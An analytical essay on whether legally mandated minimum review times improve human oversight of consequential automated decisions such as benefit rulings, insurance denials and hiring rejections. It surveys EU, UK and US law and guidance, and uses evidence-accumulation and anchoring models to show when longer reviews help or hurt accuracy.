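# Mandatory review periods for consequential automated decisions: does more time improve human oversight?

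## What a mandatory review period is and why people propose one

A mandatory review period is a rule that sets a minimum time before a person may act on the output of an automated system. It applies when software helps decide something important to someone, such as a pension or a hospital treatment, and a human reviewer has to check the result. Many laws already require this check, and the proposal is to add a minimum time for it.

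Officials in the US state of Nevada, for example, planned a tool that would draft rulings to approve, deny or modify unemployment benefit claims, based on the hearing transcript and the documents in the file. A human referee would review each draft, then sign and issue it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would have to revise it, and the state employment department would then investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes, according to *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW.

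Suppose a draft decision refuses a claim on the ground that the claimant quit her job, but on page 14 of the transcript the employer admits cutting her shifts to nothing. Whether the refusal stands depends on whether the referee reads as far as page 14.

### Four types of rule

Under a minimum review time of, say, ten minutes, the referee cannot approve or reject the draft until ten minutes have passed. The referee can cite this rule to a supervisor who wants the case closed in five minutes, but can no longer close an obvious case in two. The rule also does nothing to bring page 14 onto the screen. The extra minutes matter little to this claimant, but they add up across the queue. In seven working hours, a referee can close 84 cases at five minutes each but only 42 at ten, so unless the agency hires more referees, the people at the back of the queue wait about twice as long.

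Delayed display withholds the draft but leaves the file open. For the first ten minutes the referee has the transcript and no proposed answer, and can either form a view of the case or sit idle. The total time may be the same as under a lock, but the referee has a chance to consider the claimant's case before seeing the draft. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) asks auditors to consider a similar design, in which the system's output appears only on request or after the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

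A holding period delays a refusal from taking effect for a set interval, during which the claimant can object. It does not set a minimum time for the referee to spend on the decision. A 1988 US law has a roughly similar rule for computer matching, in which one agency compares its records with another's to find people whose benefits should change. According to the Social Security Administration's staff manual *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), the agency must independently verify the matched data and notify the recipient before taking any adverse action. The agency need not verify some matches that cover only identity and the amount of a federal benefit, where confidence in the data is high.

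State welfare programmes had to follow the same law. By June 1990 more than half of the states had adopted its 30-day notice, according to GAO's *Computer Matching Act*, a report by the auditor of the US Congress. Nearly all of those states had minimum periods of 30 to 40 days; they also expected the provisions to be costly and hoped that Congress would amend them. A hold helps someone already drawing benefits, who keeps the money while she contests the decision, more than someone waiting for a first payment, who gets time to object but no benefits in the meantime.

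A time allotment is the working time that an employer budgets for each case. If the agency plans for thirty minutes per draft, the referee can spend ten on a simple one and save the rest for a transcript of 200 pages. This is the loosest of the four rules because nothing locks. *Human review*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes this approach and advises organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and the resources to spend appropriate time on it. An employer can set the allotment too low. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, proposed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal for deregulation, which a post on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment treats as rubber-stamping. The allotment also matters under the other rules. If a ten-minute lock is combined with a quota that assumes five minutes per case, the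 referee will probably make up the difference from breaks or unpaid hours.

### What can go wrong in a review

ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* follows UK law in defining an automated decision as one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and is made without meaningful human involvement. Decision-support software makes a recommendation and leaves the final decision to a person. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (2024), a study of benefits adjudication, gives Michigan's fraud-detection algorithm as an example of an autonomous system and notes that government AI often looks quite different. Nevada's tool is designed as decision support. But if the referee signs whatever it produces, the tool is in effect deciding claims, which EDPS discusses as "quasi-automation".

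The EDPS defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene, so mere presence does not qualify. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person can be a required step in every decision without providing any oversight.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence. Automation bias can lead to overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output, but overreliance can also have other causes. A referee who reads page 14 but misunderstands it can accept a bad refusal without automation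 bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI assistance, so more than half had other causes.

A wrongful override is the opposite mistake, in which the referee changes a draft that was right. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* that people who distrust a system will overrule correct answers that look odd, even though finding what people consider counterintuitive may be one reason for having the system. Anchoring, a subtler mistake, is staying too close to the first answer one has seen. If the draft disqualifies the claimant for twenty weeks, a referee who notices the problem with her shifts may cut the penalty to ten weeks, but would have imposed none without seeing the draft.

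Green reads the research as showing that people are prone to relying on inaccurate recommendations and to discounting accurate ones. A review rule has to limit both mistakes. Making reviewers suspicious of every draft decision would reduce overreliance but very likely increase wrongful overrides.

### The argument for a minimum

The case for a mandatory review period is a short chain:

1. The reviewer is there to catch the system's errors.
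2. Catching errors takes time.
3. Employers gain from speed, and so they cut that time.
4. Reviewers cannot refuse the pace that their employer sets.
5. Therefore a rule must protect the time.

Premise 1 is a claim about purpose. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and describes their intent as quality control, to guard against mistaken or biased predictions. The EU's AI Act will require effective oversight of high-risk systems, though *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* puts the start for one large group of them at 2 December 2027, after a postponement. Crootof and colleagues complicate the premise by listing nine kinds of role that a person in an automated process may play, only one of which covers error correction. Some of the other roles would give a minimum review time a different purpose. If the person is there to add friction, as when a regulator requires human approval of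 each trade to slow down high-frequency trading, the delay achieves this even if nobody reads anything. If the person is there to answer for the decision, time is a matter of fairness to the reviewer. Crootof and colleagues think a reviewer can legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. And if the person is there only so that an agency can point to someone, requiring them to spend ten minutes on a case does not help the claimant.

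The evidence for premise 2 comes from models of judgement and laboratory experiments. The basic premise is hard to deny, since reviewers have to read a page to know what it says, but it is harder to say how much time a review takes. EDPS contrasts checking that a photograph shows a person driving with judging whether it shows an offence, which may well take longer. Any single number of minutes will therefore be too long for some cases and too short for others. Extra time also won't help if the relevant page is missing from the file.

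Testing premise 3 requires records of deployed systems, including the targets that managers set. Nevada's five minutes are consistent with the premise. So is the average of 1.2 seconds per request for doctors at the health insurer Cigna, a figure the Minnesota Medical Association reports from court records. EDPS also cites Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review. Speed is not bad in itself, and Nevada's claimants presumably want their rulings soon. Premise 3 therefore also requires showing that the employer, who keeps the savings, does not suffer the consequences of a wrong refusal.

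Premise 4 concerns power at work. The best evidence for it would come from cases in which an employer changed only the time allowed per case, but accounts of particular offices also offer some evidence. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and client advisers could override it. EDPS reports that the advisers had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. This supports the premise but raises a problem for the conclusion, because more time would have done little for an adviser whose manager had forbidden overrides.

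The argument also has a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. Protecting the time helps only if reviewers spend it on checking, and none of the four premises establishes that they will. Researchers can test whether they do through experiments that impose a wait and through the record of professions that adopted minimum times.

### The argument against

Opponents object that a mandatory wait doesn't ensure that the reviewer gives the claimant's case the attention it needs. A referee can spend a ten-minute lock answering email, and one who has read the file in four minutes has to wait another six. Reviewers may also evade more demanding designs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with people who check the work of AI programmers, warns that a forced step may improve the average result in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to type meaningless text. Even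 useful friction may help only in moderation. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes research on brief pauses in chatbot conversations, in which too little friction left users skimming and too much burdened them needlessly.

Delay also harms people. Some of the 42 claimants whom the ten-minute lock pushes into the next day had correct draft approvals and are waiting for rent money. The higher the share of correct drafts, the larger the share of delayed claimants who gain nothing from the check. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, questions the check itself. She finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human in the loop most strongly where the stakes are highest, given the evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. If the software is more accurate than the referee, longer reviews could lead to more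 wrongful overrides.

Green objects that oversight rules lend legitimacy to algorithms agencies should not be using and give the public a false sense of security. A visible ten-minute minimum could make that worse because it looks like diligence.

The two sides agree on more than it may seem. Hardly anyone defends reviews of 1.2 seconds, and the opponents' examples mostly show problems with locks and holds. Much of the criticism doesn't apply to a time allotment, because reviewers can move on when they finish, although someone still has to pay for the allotted time.

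### Correlation and mandate

People who favour a minimum review time often point out that careful reviewers take longer. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that requiring more time would make reviewers more careful.

Suppose an agency has ten referees with equal caseloads. Five read the file, take ten minutes and catch 80 per cent of wrong drafts. The other five sign after thirty seconds and catch 10 per cent. The agency's records would show that ten-minute reviews catch eight times as many errors, which is a reason to propose a lock that stops anyone from signing for ten minutes. The lock's effect would depend on why the fast referees are fast, which those records don't show. If they trust the software, they will wait out the lock and still catch 10 per cent, leaving the office's overall rate at 45 per cent. If they are rushing to meet a quota, and the agency relaxes the quota when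 it introduces the lock, they may start reading the files, and the office could catch 80 per cent.

Correlation can also make longer reviews look harmful. Referees spend more time on difficult files and make more mistakes on them, so an agency might find that its slowest reviews are its least accurate even if the extra time didn't cause the errors.

A reviewer can wait out a lock without reading the case, and something similar happened in an experiment on essay writing. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) had 398 people each write an essay under one of four arrangements, two of which began with a chatbot that would coach them but not write for them. In one of these, full assistance became available once the draft contained a position and a supporting argument. In the other, it became available after the same elapsed time as for a matched participant in the first group, whatever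 the writer had done. Sixty people received the timed unlock before they submitted their essays, and 38 of them had not yet written a position and an argument, including 16 who had written nothing. Writing an essay differs from reviewing a benefit claim, and the timed group had no ruling to get right. Still, most of the 60 had waited as long as their matched participants without doing the same work.

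A mandate also makes review time a poor measure of oversight. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) counts the time reviewers spend among the signs of genuine oversight, along with correction rates, training and the reasons for rejecting an output. When referees choose their own pace, an inspector can take a thirty-second review as a sign that the referee may not have checked the case. Once the law requires every review to last at least ten minutes, a referee who reads the transcript and one who answers email leave the same record. The agency then has to find out in some other way who is checking, for instance by placing known mistakes among the real cases and counting how many each referee catches.

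## What laws and regulators say about reviewers' time

The general laws on automated decisions in the EU, the UK and California set no minimum time for human review, and neither do the laws on AI in health-insurance denials in California, Arizona and Texas. They instead describe the reviewer as a competent person who can see the facts of the case and has the authority to change the result. Some narrower statute may set a minimum time, but legislators have no well-known model to copy.

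### What makes a human check count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The article doesn't define "solely" or specify how long a human must spend on a decision.

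Europe's data protection authorities explained what counts as human involvement in guidelines they revised in 2018. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. That last point comes closest to a rule about time, since long files take longer to consider, but the authorities gave no figure.

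The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. The new articles also write the test of meaningful human involvement into law.

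ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on the new articles, gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
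- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the human took part. The list isn't exhaustive, so time could be a sixth criterion, but the ICO has not added it. The draft's references to timing mean that the review must come before the organisation applies the decision.

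Suppose Nevada's referee worked in Leeds, where refusing a benefit would be a significant decision under the draft. If she reads the transcript in four minutes, finds the admission on page 14 and can rewrite the ruling, she seems to meet all five criteria. If she answers email for ten minutes and then signs, she still has the training and the authority, but she has not reviewed anything. A ten-minute lock is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a lawful review.

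The guidance on automated decisions was still forthcoming on 13 November 2026, according to ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising. ICO (2026) consulted on the guidance from 31 March to 29 May, and ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in preparation, gives winter 2026 for the final text. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September with the same powers, according to DCMS's notice *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

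California's privacy agency has written a similar test. Its rules on automated decision-making technology apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. Businesses already using such technology must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules do not apply if a business's reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The agency set no minimum time for the analysis.

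In all three jurisdictions, a decision is exempt from the rules on automated decisions if a genuine human reviewer is involved. This gives an organisation a reason to employ a reviewer, but also to spend as little on the review as the law allows. The reviewer's training and authority are fairly easy to document. The organisation can save the most by cutting the time spent on each case, and no legislator has specified how long that should be.

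### The AI Act and the second reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

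"Support" might include time, though the Act doesn't say so explicitly. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, adds time to its own list of what a reviewer needs. It also notes that the organisation using the system controls how long reviewers have and how managers measure their productivity, so even a well-designed product can be used where reviewers have no time to question it.

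Article 14(5) adds a stricter check for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a station camera to a watchlist. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Article does not specify how long each person must spend. According to the Act's preamble, the requirement should not cause unnecessary delays, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically.

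How much a second reviewer helps depends on how many errors each reviewer catches and whether they miss the same ones. If two careful reviewers each catch 80 per cent of wrong matches and make mistakes independently, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of wrong matches get past both. If each catches only 10 per cent, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent get through. If both trust the software, they will miss the same errors, and the figure rises towards the 90 per cent that one such reviewer would let through alone. A second reviewer also increases wrongful overrides, because either person can block a match. If each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct matches, an independent pair rejects almost 10 per cent.

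The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, from parallel checks, in which neither person knows what the other has concluded. Parallel checks limit the influence of the first judgement on the second. The word "separately" in the Act seems to favour parallel checks, although a log entry can't show whether the two people conferred.

The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of biometric identification. The rule also hasn't taken effect yet, because the EU postponed the duties for biometric identification and other high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products that already need safety approval start on 2 August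 2028.

### When a glance counts as no check

A decision can still legally count as "solely automated" if the person who approved it reviewed it in a hurry. Courts and regulators decide this by looking at what the person contributed.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases brought by several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part had been little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions under Article 22. The court did not say how long a review would need to be, and its reasoning would apply equally to an employee who kept a file open for an hour without influencing the outcome. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an 825 million euro fine on Uber.

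Haste is a clearer factor in a case study from the UK regulator, although this is an illustration in a report and not a ruling. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager whose software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated.

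This manager could open every candidate's answers and had the power to advance any of them, and fell short only by not reading them all. The case study therefore addresses attention more directly than the statutory wording does. It also shows that one person can be meaningfully involved in some decisions and not in others within the same recruitment round, so an employer can't establish meaningful involvement by pointing to the manager's job description.

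Evidence indicated that most employers the ICO dealt with were using their tools to make solely automated decisions, although these employers believed the tools only supported decisions. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals automated rejections entirely.

A minimum review time might not have helped the red candidates. A one-minute lock on each of the 300 rejections would have taken five hours in total, but a manager who trusted the colours could have spent those hours on the green applications.

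In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank's refusal of a loan. The EDPS similarly recommends that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own. Under either approach, a decision can count as automated even if a human reviewer had plenty of time at the end of the process.

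### Deadlines and notice periods

The time limits in these laws mostly restrict how long the affected person has to wait. An organisation has one month under the GDPR to respond to a request for human intervention, with up to two more months for complex or numerous requests. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, entitles couriers and drivers to a written reply within two weeks of requesting a review of certain decisions.

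The same directive requires a human to take any decision to close a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people for effective oversight, and the directive protects those people from dismissal and other penalties for doing that work, including when they override the system. This protection is directly relevant to the premise that reviewers cannot refuse their employer's pace. It addresses the problem of the Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides, but it is less clear how far it would help a reviewer whose manager complains only that they are slow.

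US health-insurance laws set a deadline for the review and describe what it must involve. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The insurer generally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours in an urgent case. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Texas goes further and bars the firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system, even partly, to deny them.

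None of the three states sets a minimum review time, so the average of 1.2 seconds per request reported for Cigna's doctors would not in itself break a numerical limit. A patient would have to argue that nobody can consider a clinical history in 1.2 seconds. That argument seems easy to win, but it would be harder to win against an insurer whose doctors took four minutes. A minimum would settle such borderline cases without a lawsuit, though it would also let insurers cite compliance when a doctor had spent the time badly.

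The deadlines don't explain reviews that last seconds, since a ten-minute review uses less than a quarter of one per cent of 72 hours. The limiting factor is the number of doctors. An insurer could meet both a ten-minute minimum and a 72-hour deadline by hiring more doctors or by approving more requests without review.

Some laws require a minimum number of days, but they give that time to the person affected, as with the 30-day notice in the US computer-matching law. New York City requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using certain automated hiring tools on them. Candidates can use those days to ask for an alternative process or an accommodation, but the city sets no minimum time for the employer's reviewer to consider the result.

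Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model helps build the next one ("We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", November 2026). This wait would apply to model development and would not give anyone more time to review an individual decision.

### What the guidance asks for

Guidance for organisations addresses reviewers' time more explicitly than the statutes do. In its September 2025 paper, the EDPS asks organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review". It does not specify how much time that is, and it disclaims any legal interpretation.

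The EDPS's follow-up, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), is more concrete. Its item on realistic timeframes lists a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and compulsory "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. The cool-down periods give reviewers rest but don't add time for any one case. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of compliance.

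A limit on the number of cases a reviewer handles per shift also determines the average time available for each case. The weakness is that the EDPS lets each institution set its own limit. An institution could formally comply with a maximum of 1,000 drafts per seven-hour shift, which would leave reviewers about 25 seconds for each draft.

Most of the remaining items are ways to measure whether oversight works. The EDPS suggests tracking error detection and override frequency, auditing a sample of decision logs, and regularly planting anomalies to test how accurately and quickly operators respond. In its audit toolkit, the ICO similarly suggests a "mystery shopping" exercise that gives reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. Such tests are especially important because reviewers can have motives that extra time won't change. In the European Commission's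 experiment with 1,400 professionals, for example, employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

The UK could set a minimum review time without a new Act of Parliament. Article 22D of the UK GDPR lets a minister specify, in regulations that Parliament must approve, cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. This power seems to allow a rule that reviewing a benefit refusal for less than two minutes does not count as meaningful involvement.

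A mandatory review period might also lead organisations to drop the reviewer. UK law now permits many solely automated decisions if the organisation informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO therefore lets employers choose between involving a human meaningfully in every decision and applying those safeguards. An employer that finds the required review time too expensive can choose the safeguards, and a person will then look only at the cases of candidates who complain. That option is narrower in the EU, where Article 22 of the GDPR still prohibits solely automated decisions by default.

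## Models of how time changes a reviewer's accuracy

To set a minimum review time, a legislator would need to know how much accuracy each extra minute adds. People who answer faster make more mistakes, and slowing down helps a lot at first and then less and less. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Models of the trade-off show what the right minimum depends on, but they can't supply the number for benefit claims, because researchers have mostly tested them on much simpler tasks.

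### Evidence accumulation

Many of these models treat a decision as a running tally of evidence, to which each moment spent on the case adds a little for one answer or the other. Some of the evidence is misleading, so the tally fluctuates, but on average it moves towards the right answer. Someone who has to answer very early may do so while the tally still favours the wrong answer.

Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, apply the idea to operators who examine evidence from drones and whom a computer tells how long to spend on each item. Suppose the tally moves towards the right answer by μ per second on average, with random noise of size σ. After t seconds it has a mean of μt and a standard deviation of σ√t. The operator answers correctly if the tally is above zero, and the probability of that is

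Φ(μt / σ√t) = Φ(k√t), where k = μ/σ.

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and k measures how clear the evidence is. The formula assumes that both answers are equally likely and that the operator starts with no leaning. With an illustrative k of 0.2, it gives these figures:

| Time on the case | Accuracy | Gain per second since the row above |
|---|---|---|
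| 0 seconds | 50% | – |
| 10 seconds | 74% | 2.4 points |
| 25 seconds | 84% | 0.7 points |
| 60 seconds | 94% | 0.3 points |
| 120 seconds | 99% | 0.08 points |

The first ten seconds add 24 percentage points to accuracy, while the second minute adds fewer than five. Clearer evidence can replace time, because doubling k has the same effect as quadrupling t. A display that made the evidence twice as clear would raise accuracy at ten seconds from 74 to 90 per cent, which would otherwise take 40 seconds. For Nevada's referee, a link from the draft to page 14 of the transcript might make the evidence that much clearer.

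However, reviewers of AI outputs usually start with a leaning. A reviewer who knows that the tool is right 90 per cent of the time should start with her tally strongly favouring the draft. If the formula includes this leaning and k stays at 0.2, she overturns 2 per cent of wrong drafts after five seconds, 13 per cent after ten, 46 per cent after 25 and 80 per cent after 60. On these numbers, raising a review from 1.2 seconds to five would achieve almost nothing, because she wouldn't yet have seen enough to outweigh the tool's record. A low catch rate in fast reviews therefore doesn't prove automation bias, since a reviewer who trusted the tool exactly as much as it deserved would also have one.

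The formula overestimates accuracy in long reviews because it assumes that every second brings new evidence. If the referee has learned everything in the file after 60 seconds, her accuracy stays at 94 per cent however long she keeps it open. *Vision for the blind* discusses work by Watamaniuk and Sekuler, who found that when people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, their accuracy improved only up to about 400 to 450 milliseconds of viewing. A reviewer would need longer than that to take in a transcript.

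People may also stop using evidence before it runs out. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* distinguishes decisions where the researcher sets the time of the response from decisions where people answer once their tally of evidence reaches a threshold. A lock resembles the first kind, but reviewers may still stop weighing evidence at a threshold. In *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence*, monkeys judged the direction of motion, and for three of them the experimenters controlled how long the motion lasted. The model that explains those three monkeys' choices still has a threshold, after which further evidence has no effect. A referee who makes up her mind in thirty seconds may likewise gain nothing from the other nine and a half minutes of a ten-minute lock. The t in the formula must therefore be the time spent weighing evidence, which can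 be much shorter than the lock.

It is uncertain how far these models apply to case files. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* leaves the role of these thresholds outside perceptual tasks for future research. Evidence in a file also arrives unevenly. A referee who reads a page every thirty seconds learns nothing about the cut shifts until the seventh minute, when she reaches page 14, so a five-minute minimum would not help this claimant. Across thousands of files, where the decisive page varies in position, the curve of accuracy against time would probably be smooth again.

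### Why reviewers stop early

Anchoring may happen because people stop adjusting their estimates before they are accurate. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) models people as starting from an initial number, the anchor, and adjusting it in small steps. Each step takes the same amount of time, but the error shrinks by a roughly constant proportion, so each step removes less error than the one before. A person who values both time and accuracy stops when the next step would improve the estimate too little to justify the time. The estimate is then still too close to the anchor, even though stopping there was a sensible use of time.

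Suppose the draft disqualifies the claimant for twenty weeks when the right answer is zero, and each step of reconsideration removes a fifth of the remaining error. Over four steps, the penalty the referee has in mind would fall to 16 weeks, then 12.8, 10.2 and 8.2. If she finds a step as burdensome as 2.5 weeks of error, she takes the third step, which removes 2.6 weeks, but not the fourth, which would remove only 2, and she imposes about ten weeks. If she finds a step only as burdensome as one week of error, she takes seven steps and imposes about four weeks.

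Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether penalising people for taking time matters in this way. Participants first said whether a bus would leave before or after a time the researchers gave as an anchor, then predicted when it would leave. In some rounds, they lost 30 of a possible 100 points for every second they took. They moved 37.2 per cent of the way from the anchor to the actual departure time without the penalty, and 28.2 per cent with it. Although nobody could have closed the whole gap, because departures varied at random, removing the penalty increased the adjustment by only nine percentage points.

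Similarly, under a lock, another look at the file no longer delays the referee's next claim, though it still takes effort. The model therefore predicts that she will adjust further under a lock if she had been stopping early because of the queue, but that little will change if she had been stopping because of the effort.

Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2025), in *Pause before action*, used Lieder's model to simulate people judging whether more than half the squares in a grid were black. Each simulated person could make up to 150 adjustments. For difficult grids, the best stopping point came after 95 adjustments on average when there was no penalty for thinking longer, and after 23 when there was one. The earlier stopping point depends partly on the size of the penalty they chose, which for 150 adjustments was half the value of maximum accuracy. The model also assumes that the person who does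 the thinking gets the benefit of accuracy. A reviewer has to spend the extra time, but most of the benefit goes to the claimant, so the reviewer's best stopping point will usually come too early for the claimant. This difference in interests is probably the best economic argument for a mandatory review period.

*Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* attributes anchoring to excessive reliance on initial beliefs rather than to early stopping. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses both ideas. It treats time as a resource that helps people move away from an AI's answer, but its formula for anchoring gives that answer too much weight. Suppose the tool's record makes a draft three times as likely to be right as wrong, while what the referee has read so far makes it four times as likely to be wrong. If she weighs the two correctly, she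 overturns the draft. If she counts the draft twice, 3 × 3 = 9 outweighs 4 and she signs it. Extra time alone would not change these weights. More reading could still lead her to overturn the draft, but the file would have to supply evidence against it stronger than nine to one, when anything stronger than three to one should have been enough.

### When checking costs more than it gains

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose, not always consciously, whether to check an AI's answer or accept it, and that they accept it when checking takes more effort than it is worth to them. They reject the idea that overreliance is an inevitable feature of human thinking.

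They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle alone took the most effort, but made no clear difference in the others. People overrelied on the AI more when the same route was described in words, which were tedious to follow, than when it was highlighted. In one version the route turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

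A maze has a definite answer that anyone can verify, which isn't always true of a benefit claim. The studies also didn't impose a minimum review time, though they do support the claim that effort and reward affect checking.

The same reasoning shows why a referee may not think checking is worth her time. If 10 per cent of drafts are wrong and a careful ten-minute check catches 80 per cent of those, she has to check 12.5 drafts on average to catch one error, which takes about two hours. If the agency improves the tool so that only 2 per cent of drafts are wrong, catching one error takes more than ten hours. Signing without reading therefore becomes more tempting as the tool improves. Two hours of checking might seem worthwhile to a claimant about to lose twenty weeks of benefits, but the referee has to meet a quota.

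In both accounts, the reviewer weighs whether further checking is worthwhile. But Lieder's reviewer starts to reconsider the draft and gives up too soon, while the reviewer that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe may never start. A lock seems more likely to help the reviewer who gives up too soon. For one who never starts, it means that checking takes no extra time, but checking still takes effort and the reward for finding an error is no greater. An agency with such reviewers would probably achieve more by making errors easier to spot or by giving reviewers credit for the ones they find.

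### The accuracy of a reviewed decision

Catching more errors doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate overall, because a reviewer who looks for longer may also overturn more drafts that were right. Rastogi and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula. A reviewed yes-or-no decision can end up right in two ways: the AI was right and the reviewer kept its answer, or the AI was wrong and the reviewer overturned it. If p is the AI's accuracy, then

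accuracy = p × (share of right outputs kept) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong outputs overturned).

The formula works because a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so overturning a wrong output always produces the right one. It would need changing for decisions such as the length of a penalty, where the referee can correctly reject twenty weeks but replace it with ten, which is also wrong.

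Suppose a longer review raises the share of wrong drafts that referees overturn from 30 to 50 per cent, but lowers the share of right drafts they keep from 97 to 94 per cent. These are invented figures, and they look like a good exchange, with 20 points gained for three lost. The result depends on how good the tool was to begin with:

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
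| Referee signs everything | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Short review | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Longer review | 89.6% | 80.8% |

With the better tool, the longer review makes decisions slightly worse than no review. Out of 1,000 drafts from that tool, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. The extra time leads referees to correct 20 more of the wrong drafts, but also to make 27 more of the right ones wrong. With the weaker tool, they correct 60 more wrong drafts and make 21 more right ones wrong.

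The gain, 0.20 × (1 − p), equals the loss, 0.03 × p, when p = 0.20 / 0.23, or about 0.87. If the tool is more accurate than that, the longer review lowers accuracy.

This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be. At p = 0.9, the longer review is still worthwhile if missing a wrong draft does more than 1.35 times (27/20) as much harm as overturning a right one. An agency that considers wrongful refusals much worse than wrongful payments could reasonably require the longer review for draft refusals only.

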